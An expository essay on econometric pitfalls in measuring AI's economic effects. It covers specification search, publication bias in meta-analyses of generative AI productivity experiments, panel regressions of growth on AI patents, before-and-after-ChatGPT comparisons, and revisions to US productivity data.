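In his 1983 article "Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics", Edward Leamer used data on murder rates in US states to show that executions could appear either to prevent murders or to cause them, depending on which control variables the analyst considered essential. He urged economists to report how much their results changed across reasonable specifications.

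Economists studying growth had proposed dozens of explanations for differences between countries, but had only about a hundred countries to test them on. In 1992, Ross Levine and David Renelt tested whether variables from this research held up across different specifications. Almost all of them failed under a very strict standard, which rejected a variable if even one specification made it insignificant or reversed its sign.

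Xavier Sala-i-Martin thought this standard was too strict. In "I Just Ran Two Million Regressions" (1997), he took 62 variables from earlier studies and kept three of them in every regression. He tested each of the other 59 alongside every possible set of three from the remaining 58, which took 30,856 regressions per variable, about 1.8 million in total. He counted a variable as significant if at least 95% of the weighted distribution of its estimated effects was on one side of zero, and 22 of the 59 passed.

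His result is a fair argument against dismissing all growth regressions. But the 30,856 regressions for each variable all use the same countries and decades, so running many of them does not correct a fault they share, such as growth causing the variable instead of the reverse.

Ioannidis, Stanley and Doucouliagos (2017), in *The Power of Bias in Economics Research*, measured statistical power across economics. They collected 159 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of all the studies on a question), covering 64,076 estimates from more than 6,700 studies. To judge the power of each estimate, they used an average of all the estimates on the same question as a stand-in for the true effect. The median power was 18% or less, so a typical study had less than a one-in-five chance of detecting the effect it was looking for.

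A study has 80% power, the usual target, only if the true effect is at least 2.8 times the standard error. If AI were adding 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, the standard error would have to be about 0.07 points or less.

Low power also exaggerates the effects that reach significance. At 18% power, the true effect is only about 1.05 standard errors, but an estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. Any significant estimate in the right direction is therefore at least 1.9 times the true effect, and about 2.4 times on average. Ioannidis and colleagues found that nearly 80% of the reported effects were exaggerated, typically by a factor of two, and a third by a factor of four or more. Their benchmark for the true effect may also be biased, so these figures are approximate.

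This exaggeration distorts the literature through publication bias, the tendency of researchers, referees and editors to report significant or expected results and leave out the others. Gechert and colleagues compared 24 economics meta-analyses with conventional wisdom on the same questions. After correction for bias, 17 of the effects were substantially closer to zero than economists commonly thought, or had the opposite sign.

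### Publication bias in research on AI and productivity

Meta-analysts usually look for publication bias by comparing small studies with large ones. Small studies have large standard errors, so their estimates should scatter widely on both sides of the true effect. If researchers discard the disappointing ones, the small studies that remain will show larger effects than the big studies do. A simple test fits

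estimateᵢ = β + δ·SEᵢ + error

where SE is the standard error. A positive δ suggests bias, and β is the predicted estimate from a perfectly precise study.

Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, applied this test to 1,161 estimates from 41 studies, mostly experiments in which people performed a task with or without generative AI. Their preferred average was a productivity gain of 16.7%. When they used the equation above, δ was significant and the estimated gain fell to 7.4%. When they replaced the standard error with its square, the estimate was 16.7% again. They settled on about 17% and concluded that publication bias was not a major factor.

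They followed standard practice in using the square of the standard error once the simpler equation showed an effect above zero, because the simpler equation tends to understate real effects. But they had chosen their preferred averaging model by the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra coefficients, with lower scores being better. The equation with the standard error scored −71, and the one with its square scored 10. By that criterion, the 7.4% estimate comes from the better model. A reader could reasonably take 7% to 17% as the range.

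The abstracts in this literature suggest larger gains than the full results. Twenty of the studies Coupé and Wu reviewed state a percentage gain in the abstract, and those gains average about 33%, compared with a median of 14.7% across all the estimates.

A second meta-analysis shows why a gap between small and large studies is hard to interpret. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 estimates of the effect on programmers. The average gain was 0.33 standard deviations, and small studies reported significantly larger gains. But the trim-and-fill method, which estimates how many studies with less favourable results are missing, found none. Maier and colleagues suggest that the gap may reflect real differences between settings. The gain was 0.73 standard deviations in laboratories, 0.19 in companies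 and 0.01 in open-source projects, and only the laboratory gain differed significantly from zero.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same combination in a much larger collection of 420 papers. People working with generative AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, small studies reported larger gains, and trim-and-fill again added no studies. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that this does not rule out bias. They included only peer-reviewed papers, so their data omit any unpublished experiments.

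Given these meta-analyses, selective publication is unlikely to explain all of the gains in experiments, although the average gain may be half what the headlines suggest. The meta-analyses do not cover regressions of national growth on AI. Closer evidence comes from Schneider (2025), *Do robots boost productivity?*, which reviews 85 studies of industrial robots, 30 of which compare countries, regions or cities. Data on these robots go back to the 1990s. The average partial correlation between robots and productivity, with other variables held constant, was 0.093. When Schneider gave more weight to precise estimates, it fell to 0.010, well below the 0.07 that economists conventionally call small. He also found strong evidence of publication bias in favour of positive results.

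Findings on jobs and wages differ again. An abstract titled *Assessing the impact of AI on the labor market* summarises 371 estimates from 19 studies published between 2019 and 2024, and reports no publication bias and no significant effect on labour market outcomes. Generative AI was not in wide use for most of that period.

Corrections of this kind would work badly on growth regressions that use trending levels. The corrections treat estimates with small standard errors as precise and give them more weight. In a spurious regression, the usual standard error is several times too small, so the least reliable studies could get the most weight.

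### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to demand stronger evidence from each test. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5% however much the tests overlap. With 14 tests, each needs a p-value below 0.0036. For 15 independent observations, this raises the correlation needed for significance from 0.51 to 0.70, so the tests also miss more real effects. In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict alternative that limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results.

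Both corrections assume that the original p-values are valid. With 50 observations and 14 tests, the Bonferroni correction requires a correlation of about 0.41 for significance, and half of all pairs of unrelated driftless random walks are correlated more strongly than that. An analyst has to deal with the trends before correcting for the search.

Halbert White's reality check, published in 2000, allows for overlap between the candidates, so twenty near-copies of one model count as little more than one. White designed it for choosing the best of many forecasting models or trading rules. The analyst first calculates each candidate's average margin over a benchmark and notes the largest. She then draws new samples from the record in blocks of neighbouring dates, keeping the results of all candidates together. In each new sample, she subtracts each candidate's original average margin from its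 new one and records the largest difference. The p-value is the share of samples in which this difference is at least as large as the original winning margin.

This method works only if the analyst includes every candidate that she or anyone else tried before choosing the best one. It also requires a long record of stationary results. Fifteen quarters contain fewer than four separate one-year blocks, which is too few to resample.

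Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson developed the specification curve for cases where many analyses are reasonable. The researcher runs all of them and plots the estimates in order of size, with the choices behind each one marked below. For the 1,296 specifications above, readers could see whether the result depended on using patents or on starting in 2010. But if every specification uses trending levels, the estimates may all agree and all be spurious. A researcher can test the whole curve by shuffling one variable and repeating the analysis, but this test fails for random walks in the same way as the permutation tests described earlier.

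Pre-registration directly addresses the problem that Gelman and Loken describe, because researchers publish their choices before seeing the data. It works well for experiments, and the meta-analyses by Maier and colleagues and Vaccaro and colleagues were both pre-registered. It is less convincing for a regression on GDP from 2010 to 2025, because any economist already knows roughly how GDP moved. Registering a regression in levels also does not make its p-value valid, because two random walks correlate just as often when the researcher chose them in advance.

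An analyst can also hold back part of the data, choose a model on the rest, and test it on the held-back part. With 15 annual observations, holding back five leaves only ten for choosing the model, and five are too few for a demanding test. Trends also make the test easier to pass. If AI patents and GDP both keep rising, a spurious relation estimated up to 2020 may predict the level of GDP in 2023 quite well. A better test is to forecast the change in GDP from past GDP and check whether adding AI patents improves the forecast. The held-back data also lose their value as a test if the analyst revises the model after seeing it fail.

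Testing a specification on future data avoids most of these difficulties because nobody can have searched the data beforehand. An economist who publishes a specification in December 2026 can test it on the figures for 2027 and 2028, although with only eight quarters of data, she could detect only a large effect.

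## Studies that regress economic growth on AI patents and investment

A panel dataset follows many countries over several years, so it has more observations than any one country's short record. For example, 30 countries over 22 years give 660 observations. Several economists have used panels to ask whether countries with more AI grow faster, and most of them measure AI by patents.

*Implications of AI innovation on economic growth* (Gonzales, 2023) has the widest coverage, with 165 countries over fifty years. *Effect of artificial intelligence on economic growth in European countries* (Kalai, Becha and Helali, 2024) looks for a long-run relation between AI and growth in Europe. *Economic Growth, AI Adoption and Human Capital Across the OECD* (Duarte, Freitas and Simões, 2026) compares several measures and methods in mostly rich countries. *Can Artificial Intelligence Drive Sustainable Growth?*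 (Özocaklı, 2026) covers the G7, China and South Korea. The August 2026 preprint *A Comparative Econometric Assessment of Regression and Time-Series Models* covers only Saudi Arabia.

| Study | AI measure | Countries and years | Method | Main estimate | What the design can exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gonzales | AI patents per million people | 165 countries, 1970–2019 | Fixed effects, GMM | Doubling patents goes with 0.25 points more annual growth in advanced economies | Permanent country differences, shocks common to all |
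| Kalai and colleagues | AI patents | 30 European countries, 2000–2021 | Panel ARDL | Long-run effect of 0.217% | Permanent country differences |
| Duarte and colleagues | AI patents, AI publications | 35 OECD countries, 1995–2017 | Panel ARDL with GMM | 1% more patents goes with about 0.1% more GDP per person, by one method only | Permanent country differences, the effect of other patents |
| Özocaklı | Technology exports, private AI investment | 9 countries, 2010–2025 and 2017–2025 | Fixed effects | No significant direct effect | Permanent country differences |
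| Saudi preprint | Internet use, all patents | 1 country, 2000–2024 | Regression on changes | No significant effect | Steady trends |

### What country and year effects remove

Gonzales found AI patents by searching a Google database for phrases such as "machine learning" and "face recognition". The study divides 1970–2019 into ten five-year periods and estimates

growthᵢₜ = aᵢ + dₜ + b·ln(Pᵢₜ) + controls + eᵢₜ

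Here i is the country, t is the period, P is AI patents per million people, and growth is the average annual growth of real GDP per person. The controls include investment, trade, inflation, education and earlier GDP per person.

The country fixed effect, aᵢ, gives each country its own average. The regression therefore ignores the fact that Switzerland is permanently richer and more inventive than Bolivia. The period effect, dₜ, absorbs anything that hit all countries equally, such as a global recession or a worldwide rise in AI patenting. If every country has data for every period, including both effects amounts to replacing each value with

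ỹᵢₜ = yᵢₜ − ȳᵢ − ȳₜ + ȳ

where the bars mark the averages for the country, the period and the whole panel. What remains is whether a country grew unusually fast, compared with the others, when it was patenting unusually heavily.

For 53 advanced economies, Gonzales estimates b at 0.367, with a standard error of 0.116. At that value, doubling AI patents is associated with 0.25 percentage points more growth a year, which is large compared with the average growth of 1.3% across the whole dataset. The estimate was significant for 1995–2019 but not for 1970–1994, and it was not significant for emerging economies.

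Ordinary spurious regression is unlikely to explain this result. The outcome is growth, and in the advanced economies, growth in one five-year period barely predicted growth in the next. The earlier simulations showed that the usual test works well when one of two unrelated series has no autocorrelation, even if the other is strongly autocorrelated.

Country and year fixed effects don't remove a confounder that changed in some countries and not in others. For example, South Korea's AI patents per head climbed from the early 1990s and overtook Japan's by the early 2010s. Its electronics industry grew over the same decades and could have raised both patents and GDP.

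Panels that use the level of GDP have a further problem. Suppose AI patents and GDP each follow a straight line in every country, with slopes αᵢ and γᵢ that have nothing to do with each other. Country and year effects remove the average slope but leave each country's departure from it:

x̃ᵢₜ = (αᵢ − ᾱ)(t − t̄) and ỹᵢₜ = (γᵢ − γ̄)(t − t̄)

The correlation across all 660 observations is then exactly the correlation between 30 pairs of slopes. A test that treats the 660 observations as independent will find a significant relation about two-thirds of the time. Standard errors clustered by country, which treat each country's years as one block, largely correct this.

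Without year effects, the countries themselves are not independent. If any two countries have a correlation of ρₓ in AI patents and ρᵧ in GDP, and patents have no effect on GDP, N countries carry about as much information as

N* = N/[1 + (N − 1)·ρₓ·ρᵧ]

independent ones. With correlations of 0.8 and 0.6, thirty countries are worth two. Almost all European economies shrank in 2009 and again in 2020, and AI patenting rose across the continent, so values like these are plausible.

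Chihwa Kao showed in 1999 that adding independent countries shrinks the estimated slope between unrelated random walks towards zero, because the countries' chance trends cancel out. But the usual t-test still rejects the true hypothesis of no relationship far too often.

### Lagged patents as instruments

Fixed effects do not settle whether patents raise growth or growth raises patents. They also give biased estimates when the regression includes the previous period's growth and each country has data for only a few periods. Economists try to solve both problems with the generalized method of moments (GMM).

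Difference GMM first takes changes, which removes the country effect. It then predicts the change in patents from the level of patents two or more periods earlier and uses only the predicted part. The earlier patents serve as "instruments", and they are valid only if they are unrelated to later shocks to growth. Growth after 2010 cannot have caused patents in 2000, but the condition would still fail if a technology boom lasted fifteen years or if firms patented because they expected growth.

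Each extra period adds more possible instruments. With T periods, a single variable supplies up to

(T − 1)(T − 2)/2

of them, which is 36 for ten periods and 231 for 23 years. When their number approaches the number of countries, the predictions fit the actual changes so closely that they bring back the reverse causation the method was meant to remove. The standard check on the instruments, the Hansen test, also loses its ability to detect a problem.

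Gonzales's GMM estimate for the advanced economies is 0.299, with 42 instruments for 53 countries. The instruments passed their test with a p-value of 0.75, but this is weak evidence that they are valid when there are so many. Gonzales acknowledges that fewer instruments would be better and capped the lags at five. Gonzales also considered "the explanatory power of the variable(s) of interest" when choosing the lags, which makes a significant result more likely.

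Duarte and colleagues were stricter, using 24 instruments for 34 countries. They also ran system GMM, which adds equations in levels and uses past changes as instruments for them. The two methods disagree:

| AI measure | Effect of last year's AI level, difference GMM | Same, system GMM |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, by applicant's country | 0.072 (significant) | −0.005 |
| Patents, by inventor's country | 0.058 (significant) | −0.002 |
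| Scientific publications | −0.009 | 0.009 |

Duarte and colleagues prefer difference GMM because it passed the specification tests, while system GMM failed or nearly failed some of them. This is a reasonable basis for choosing, but the autocorrelation test may have had little power. Differencing normally creates autocorrelation between neighbouring errors, yet the test did not detect it in the model with patents by applicant (p = 0.15).

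In the preferred model, GDP per person also closes 66% of any gap from its long-run level within a year. The system GMM estimate is 4% and not significant. The long-run effect of AI, about 0.11, is calculated by dividing 0.072 by 0.66, so an error in the speed of adjustment also makes the long-run effect wrong. When one more lag of each variable was added, the short-run effect of AI became insignificant and the long-run effect was significant only at the 10% level. The model without the extra lag did better on a standard criterion.

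Kjosevski, Petkovski and Stojkov (2027), in *Labor in the Age of AI*, show how unstable such estimates become in a very short panel. They relate labour productivity in the 27 EU countries from 2019 to 2024 to an index of how ready governments are to use AI in public services. The coefficient on the index is 0.0003 with ordinary regression, 0.0018 with fixed effects, 0.0033 with difference GMM and 0.0010 with system GMM, their preferred method.

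They argue that system GMM copes better with persistent data, and they used few lags to avoid overfitting. But in their preferred model, the coefficient on the previous year's productivity is 1.003. The usual formula for a long-run effect divides by one minus that coefficient, which would turn a positive effect of AI readiness into a negative one.

### Long-run relations in short panels

Kalai and colleagues use the pooled mean group (PMG) estimator, a version of the ARDL model for panels. In its simplest form it is

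Δyᵢₜ = cᵢ + φᵢ·(yᵢ,ₜ₋₁ − θ·xᵢ,ₜ₋₁) + gᵢ·Δxᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

Each country has its own short-run response, gᵢ, and its own speed of adjustment, φᵢ, but the long-run effect, θ, is the same for all. This compromise is sensible if Germany and Latvia adjust at different speeds but AI eventually has the same effect in both.

Kalai and colleagues use six explanatory variables: AI patents, labour force participation, investment, foreign investment, research spending and inflation. With one lag of every variable, the model must estimate eight separate coefficients for each country from only 21 usable years of data. The standard estimator also assumes that shocks in different countries are independent, which is hard to accept for 30 European economies.

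The long-run estimate is 0.217%. If this is the rise in GDP for each 1% rise in AI patents, as is usual in such models, doubling a country's AI patents would eventually raise its GDP by 16%, and a tenfold increase would raise it by 65%. These effects are too large to believe for a period that ended in 2021.

A second version of their model allows increases and decreases in AI to have different effects. It gives +0.026% for a positive shock and −0.029% for a negative one. If these are also long-run effects, they are about an eighth the size of the first estimate. The method splits AI patents into two running totals:

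x⁺ₜ = Σ max(Δxₛ, 0) and x⁻ₜ = Σ min(Δxₛ, 0), summed up to date t

The running totals of increases and decreases can each move in only one direction. Both therefore trend by construction, like Hendry's cumulative rainfall, and are prone to correlate with GDP. The difference between 0.026 and 0.029 is also too small to give much support to the claim that AI setbacks do more harm than AI advances do good.

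Pooling countries makes cointegration tests more powerful, but the tests still need enough years to estimate how each country adjusts. Özocaklı illustrates this with nine countries and 16 years of data. One test for a long-run relation between GDP, AI, energy use and other variables gave a p-value of 0.004 using the standard tables. Özocaklı then calculated p-values by bootstrapping, which resamples the data to estimate how the test behaves in a panel of that size, and none of the tests remained significant at the 5% level. Özocaklı therefore dropped the long-run analysis.

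Duarte and colleagues ran twelve cointegration tests and take the five that were significant at the 5% level as evidence of a long-run relation. The smallest p-value, 0.0008, came from the model with AI publications, where they found no effect of AI on growth.

### What AI patents measure

A patent records an invention, which may be used in a different country from the one where it was invented. A Portuguese bank that runs American fraud-detection software adds to AI use in Portugal but not to Portuguese patents.

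Patent counts also respond to patent policy. Gonzales counts about 850,000 AI patents in China and 260,000 in the United States between 1970 and 2019, and attributes the surge in Chinese patenting partly to subsidies. In Japan, patents per head fell from the mid-2000s as firms became more selective about what they registered. Neither change is strong evidence of how many firms were using AI.

AI patents are a very poor measure of AI use before 2015. Even in September 2025, fewer than 10% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Use must have been far rarer in 2005, too rare to add a quarter of a percentage point to national growth whenever patents doubled. If Gonzales's coefficient reflects something real, it is more likely the strength of a country's software and electronics industries than its use of AI.

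Gonzales counters that total patents did not show the same effect, as they should have if AI patents merely marked out inventive countries. The GMM estimate for total patents in advanced economies was only 0.010, but its standard error was 0.432. The 95% interval therefore runs from about −0.84 to 0.86 and includes the 0.299 estimated for AI patents, so the comparison cannot show that AI patents have a different effect from patents in general. Gonzales also notes that earlier research had linked other digital patents to growth in advanced economies, and the comparison leaves open whether AI patents differ from those.

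Duarte and colleagues handled this better by putting AI patents and total patents in the same regression, and AI patents remained significant in their preferred model. However, they took their AI data from Parteka and Kordalska's *Artificial intelligence and productivity* (2023). Parteka and Kordalska found little sign that AI patents had raised productivity growth in OECD countries or in a wider sample, and described their results as support for the "productivity paradox", in which technology advances without a visible gain in productivity. The two studies do not strictly contradict each other, because their outcomes and methods differ. Still, a finding that depends this much on the method is weak evidence of an effect.

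### Whether growth causes patents

Rich countries have more engineers, more research money and larger markets to protect, so they would patent more even if patents did nothing for growth. Duarte and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect richer economies to adopt AI sooner because those economies already have the infrastructure and their high wages encourage firms to replace labour. In their data, GDP per person is more closely correlated with overall innovation than with AI.

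Country fixed effects control for permanent differences in income between countries, but not for a country becoming richer and then patenting more. Simut and Bodog tested whether past GDP helps predict patents in 24 European countries, and whether past patents help predict GDP. They found that each helps predict the other. This test cannot prove causation in either direction, because a third factor might affect patents first and GDP later, but the result makes it hard to defend the claim that the influence runs only one way.

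Gonzales's fixed-effects estimate is particularly weak on timing because it compares growth and patents within the same five years. A boom in the first two years could fund the patents of the next three. Gonzales therefore also tried an outside instrument, the number of scientific papers and other non-patent sources that a country's patents cite. The argument is that scientific knowledge affects growth only after inventors turn it into patents.

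The number of citations is a valid instrument for AI patents only if economic growth doesn't affect it. But the citations come from patents, so if a boom leads firms to file more AI patents, the number of citations also rises, and the instrument has the same reverse causation problem as the patents. The estimate using this instrument was positive and significant only at the 10% level.

*Generative AI and Income Growth* applies the patent approach to newer technology and reports a statistically significant but modest association between generative AI patents and GDP per person in a global sample. The result is best described as an association because the same questions about income and invention apply.

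### A null effect with a significant interaction

Özocaklı's conclusion has two parts: AI investment alone does not raise short-run growth, but it does when a country has more renewable energy. The evidence comes from a regression for 2017–2025 that includes an interaction, meaning the product of two explanatory variables:

ln(GDP per person)ᵢₜ = aᵢ + β₁·ln(AI)ᵢₜ + β₂·ln(AI)ᵢₜ·Rᵢₜ + controls + eᵢₜ

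AI is private investment in AI companies and R is the renewable share of electricity capacity, in percent. The estimates are −0.0134 for β₁, which is not significant, and 0.0004 for β₂, which is significant at the 1% level. The effect of AI investment is therefore

β₁ + β₂·R = −0.0134 + 0.0004·R

The coefficient β₁ is the effect of AI investment in a country with no renewable capacity. All nine countries have some, so an insignificant β₁ does not show that AI investment has no effect on average. Testing the average effect requires calculating the whole expression, and its standard error, at a typical value of R.

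The expression gives +0.0014 at a renewable share of 37%, the average in the longer 2010–2025 sample, so doubling AI investment would be associated with 0.1% more GDP per person. The sign is uncertain because the published 0.0004 is rounded, and a true value of 0.00035 would make the effect slightly negative.

The significant interaction is also suspect. The outcome is the level of GDP per person, and the equation has no year effects. Both GDP per person and renewable capacity rose over the period. The interaction term multiplies the renewable share by the log of AI investment, which averages about 20, so within each country the term probably moves mainly with the renewable share. At average AI investment, one more point of renewable capacity is associated with 0.8% more GDP per person. A country that added a point or two every year while growing at an ordinary rate would produce that result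 even if AI had no effect on GDP.

Outside the interaction, the renewable share enters this regression only as a yearly change, not as a level. The interaction term may therefore pick up an effect of renewable energy itself, or merely a trend in it.

Özocaklı used GDP in levels because it appeared stationary in unit-root tests over those nine years. In the study's own tests over 2010–2025, GDP had needed differencing. Özocaklı notes that nine years are too few for one of the tests to distinguish a stationary series from one that needs differencing. The standard errors, which allow for correlation between countries, are no more reliable, because they apply a Newey–West correction to yearly totals across countries and so rest on nine data points.

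The regression for 2010–2025 uses changes in GDP, which better protects it against common trends. Its interaction term is negative, at −0.0002, and significant only at the 10% level. Özocaklı suggests that the costs of a green transition may come before its benefits. A simpler explanation is that two short samples with different AI measures gave opposite signs because neither contains much information. The longer sample measures "AI" as the average share of information technology in a country's goods and services exports, so exports of ordinary laptops would count as AI. The study also filled in missing values through 2025 by extrapolating from recent trends.

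### Twenty-four changes from one country

The Saudi preprint measures internet use and the number of patent applications by residents for any technology, but it has no measure of AI. Neither variable was significant in a regression on changes (p = 0.61 and 0.84).

This null result is weak evidence that AI had no effect. The correlation between changes in patents and changes in growth was −0.05, and with 24 observations the 95% interval runs from about −0.44 to 0.37. The preprint also used the change in the growth rate as its outcome, so the regression tests whether GDP growth rose in years when patenting rose, which is a harder effect to detect. Six of the 25 patent figures are interpolated or extrapolated.

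The internet data look wrong. According to the preprint's table, 68% of Saudis used the internet in 2000, 96% in 2008 and 55% in 2024. Internet use did not fall by two-fifths between 2008 and 2024, while smartphones were spreading. The preprint lists trade openness among its controls but has no column for it, so the internet column may contain trade figures.

Despite its null results, the preprint concludes that AI and digitalization have a delayed, cumulative and positive effect. It bases this on earlier research and on the argument that an ARDL model would be better suited to finding long-run effects, but it reports no estimates from such a model. It acknowledges its small sample and indirect measures, which are reasons to leave the question open.

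### Stronger designs

The two strongest of the five designs are those of Gonzales and of Duarte and colleagues. Gonzales uses growth as the outcome and removes shocks common to all countries. Duarte and colleagues control for other patents, limit the number of instruments and publish the versions that failed, but their equation has no year effects. Duarte and colleagues describe their findings as optimistic and in need of continual re-evaluation. The European estimates from Kalai and colleagues deserve less weight because they rely on long-run relations estimated from 22 years of data from closely linked economies.

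Evgenidis and Fasianos (2025) address causation more directly. They used machine learning to classify about 550,000 patent documents and built a long quarterly series measuring AI innovation in the United Kingdom from 1982 to 2022. They then used an instrument to isolate news about AI that did not simply reflect the state of the economy, and estimated its effects with a vector autoregression, a model in which each series depends on its own past values and those of the other series.

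This approach has two advantages over the panels. It uses about 160 quarters of data, and it estimates what happens after an unexpected advance in AI, so two series that merely rise together do not count as evidence. The result still depends on whether the instrument is unrelated to other causes of growth. The result also concerns inventions up to 2022, when hardly any British workers had used a chatbot.

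## Comparisons before and after the release of ChatGPT

To compare the economy before and after the release of ChatGPT, an analyst takes an outcome such as job openings or productivity growth, compares its average before the end of November 2022 with its average since, and attributes the difference to AI. As a regression, this is

yₜ = a + b·Dₜ + eₜ

where D is 0 before the release of ChatGPT and 1 afterwards. The estimate of b is the difference between the two averages.

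### One date gives one comparison

Suppose something else, Z, also changed permanently at the end of 2022. The outcome then depends on both:

yₜ = a + b·Dₜ + g·Zₜ + eₜ

Z always equals D, so the regression can estimate only the sum b + g. Another year of data adds twelve months in which both variables equal 1. This makes the estimate of the sum more precise but doesn't help separate the effect of AI from that of the other cause. To separate them, the analyst needs data on firms, occupations or countries that adopted AI at different times or to different degrees.

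Several other events could explain economic changes that followed the release of ChatGPT. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates eleven times between March 2022 and July 2023, and firms were finishing the burst of hiring that followed the pandemic. Both changes happened close to the release, though not at exactly the same time, so a few years of data can barely separate their effects from those of ChatGPT.

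The comparison can also mislead when nothing happened at the date. A random walk usually has a different average in the first half of a record than in the second. For a driftless walk, a step at the midpoint accounts for roughly half the variance. With 72 months of data, an R-squared of 0.5 gives a t-statistic of 8.4, which would count as overwhelming evidence of a change under the usual test.

### Share prices and job openings

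In October 2025 a chart spread on social media as the "scariest chart in the world". It plots the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' share prices, against US job openings. After the release of ChatGPT, share prices rose more than 70% while openings fell about 30%. Thompson (2025), in *Is This the New ‘Scariest Chart in the World’?*, rebuilt the chart from public data and confirmed the numbers. He also noted that openings had mostly followed share prices for decades, and that the two had not diverged like this since the survey of openings began.

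The survey covers only about 25 years, which include three recessions (2001, 2008–09 and 2020). "Unprecedented" therefore means that the pattern did not occur in those recessions, which are a small sample for judging how unusual it is.

Job openings also began to fall before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT could not have started the decline. Smith (2025) reports in *Since ChatGPT launched, job openings are down 30%* that openings peaked at 11.5 million in March 2022 and had fallen to 7.18 million by August 2025. Thompson puts the fall since November 2022 at about 33%, which implies that there were roughly 10.7 million openings then. On these figures, openings fell by about 100,000 a month in the eight months before the release and by about 107,000 a month in the 33 months after it. If the fall since November 2022 was 30%, as in Smith's title, openings fell faster before the release than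 after it.

The starting date also makes the rise in share prices look larger. They had fallen for much of 2022, so a chart that begins in November starts near a low. Smith's figures show a gain of about 74%, from 3,840 to 6,688 in September 2025. The gain is 39% when measured from the record close of about 4,797 in January 2022.

Thompson's preferred explanation for the fall in openings is monetary policy, since the Federal Reserve first raised rates in the month when openings peaked. Higher rates discourage investment and spending, and many earlier episodes support that link. But the timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first rise, on 16 March 2022, was only a quarter of a percentage point and could hardly have reversed the whole labour market within two weeks. The peak may owe more to the end of the post-pandemic hiring rush. Like the date of ChatGPT's release, the date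 of the first rate rise gives only one before-and-after comparison.

Thompson's other test is more informative because it compares sectors. Preston Mui, an economist at the research group Employ America, broke down the fall in job openings by sector. If AI were the main cause, the information sector should have lost the most. Instead, it had the smallest decline, while manufacturing, construction and energy extraction had the largest. Tariffs and high interest rates affect all three of those sectors.

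This is evidence against AI as the main cause of the overall fall, but AI could still have had a smaller effect. The official information sector includes software publishers, broadcasters and film studios, while firms that write custom software are counted under professional services. AI companies were also hiring during these years, which could have hidden losses elsewhere in the sector. Sector figures are also noisy. Smith reports that construction openings fell from 303,000 in July 2025 to 188,000 in August, a larger percentage drop in one month than the drop in all openings since ChatGPT's release.

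AI very probably contributed to the rise in share prices. JPMorgan attributed 75% of the S&P 500's returns since November 2022 to AI-related stocks. Those returns depend on what investors expect AI companies to earn, so they can be large even before AI has replaced any workers. There is little reason to think that AI also largely explains the other half of the chart.

### US productivity since 2022

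Labour productivity is output per hour worked, so its growth is approximately output growth minus growth in hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, puts productivity growth in US businesses outside farming at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Output grew by 4.9% and hours did not change.

Productivity grew by 2.4% over the four quarters to that date. About half of this growth came in the third quarter, and growth in the other three quarters averaged about 1.6% at an annual rate. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2% since 1947.

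The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated third-quarter productivity growth at 3.6%. Mutikani (2026) links the later upward revision to the upward revision of GDP in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*. Growth over four quarters had been 2.1% in the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Successive editions of the bureau's quarterly series, *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2025, 2026), show how often such revisions happen.

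| Quarter | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2025Q2 | 3.3% (September 2025) | 4.2% (August 2026) |
| 2025Q3 | 5.2% (August 2026) | 4.9% or less (December 2026) |
| 2026Q2 | 1.4% (August 2026) | 2.1% (December 2026) |
| 2026Q3 | 3.6% (November 2026) | 4.9% (December 2026) |

The second row is an inference. If 4.9% was the highest rate since 2020, the bureau must have lowered its earlier figure of 5.2%.

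According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the third estimate of a quarter's productivity growth differs from the first by between −1.0 and +1.4 percentage points about 80% of the time. Later revisions are larger. *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?* (Glaser, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) compared first estimates for 2000–2015 with the figures five years later. The typical revision was 1.64 points, up or down. Third-quarter estimates fell by about a point on average, though the sample has only sixteen of them. Revisions of this size make the 4.9% figure a weak basis for an argument.

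The choice of sector matters even more. Over the same four quarters, productivity fell by 0.1% in manufacturing and rose by 5.0% in nonfinancial corporations. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that the information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. This sector is the first place to look for an effect of AI, but AI developers' own sales may account for some of the growth. Carollo and colleagues find that these firms now produce a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output. Selling a popular new product raises a sector's output per hour whether or not the buyers become more productive.

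### The case for an AI acceleration

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, made the best-known case for an acceleration in the Financial Times in February 2026. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) summarises it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had just cut its estimate of job gains in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters estimated fourth-quarter GDP growth at 3.7%. More output from barely more workers implies higher productivity. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the past decade, and concluded that the US was entering a "harvest phase" after years of investment in AI.

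Brynjolfsson said that several more periods of sustained growth would be needed to confirm a trend, and that political or monetary shocks could offset the gains. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports that he acknowledged the data are noisy, and notes that he co-founded Workhelix, which helps businesses introduce AI.

Within days, the first official estimate put fourth-quarter GDP growth at only 1.4%, below the figure he had used, and the next two estimates were lower still. His productivity figure held up better. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) put productivity growth over the four quarters to the end of 2025 at 2.5%.

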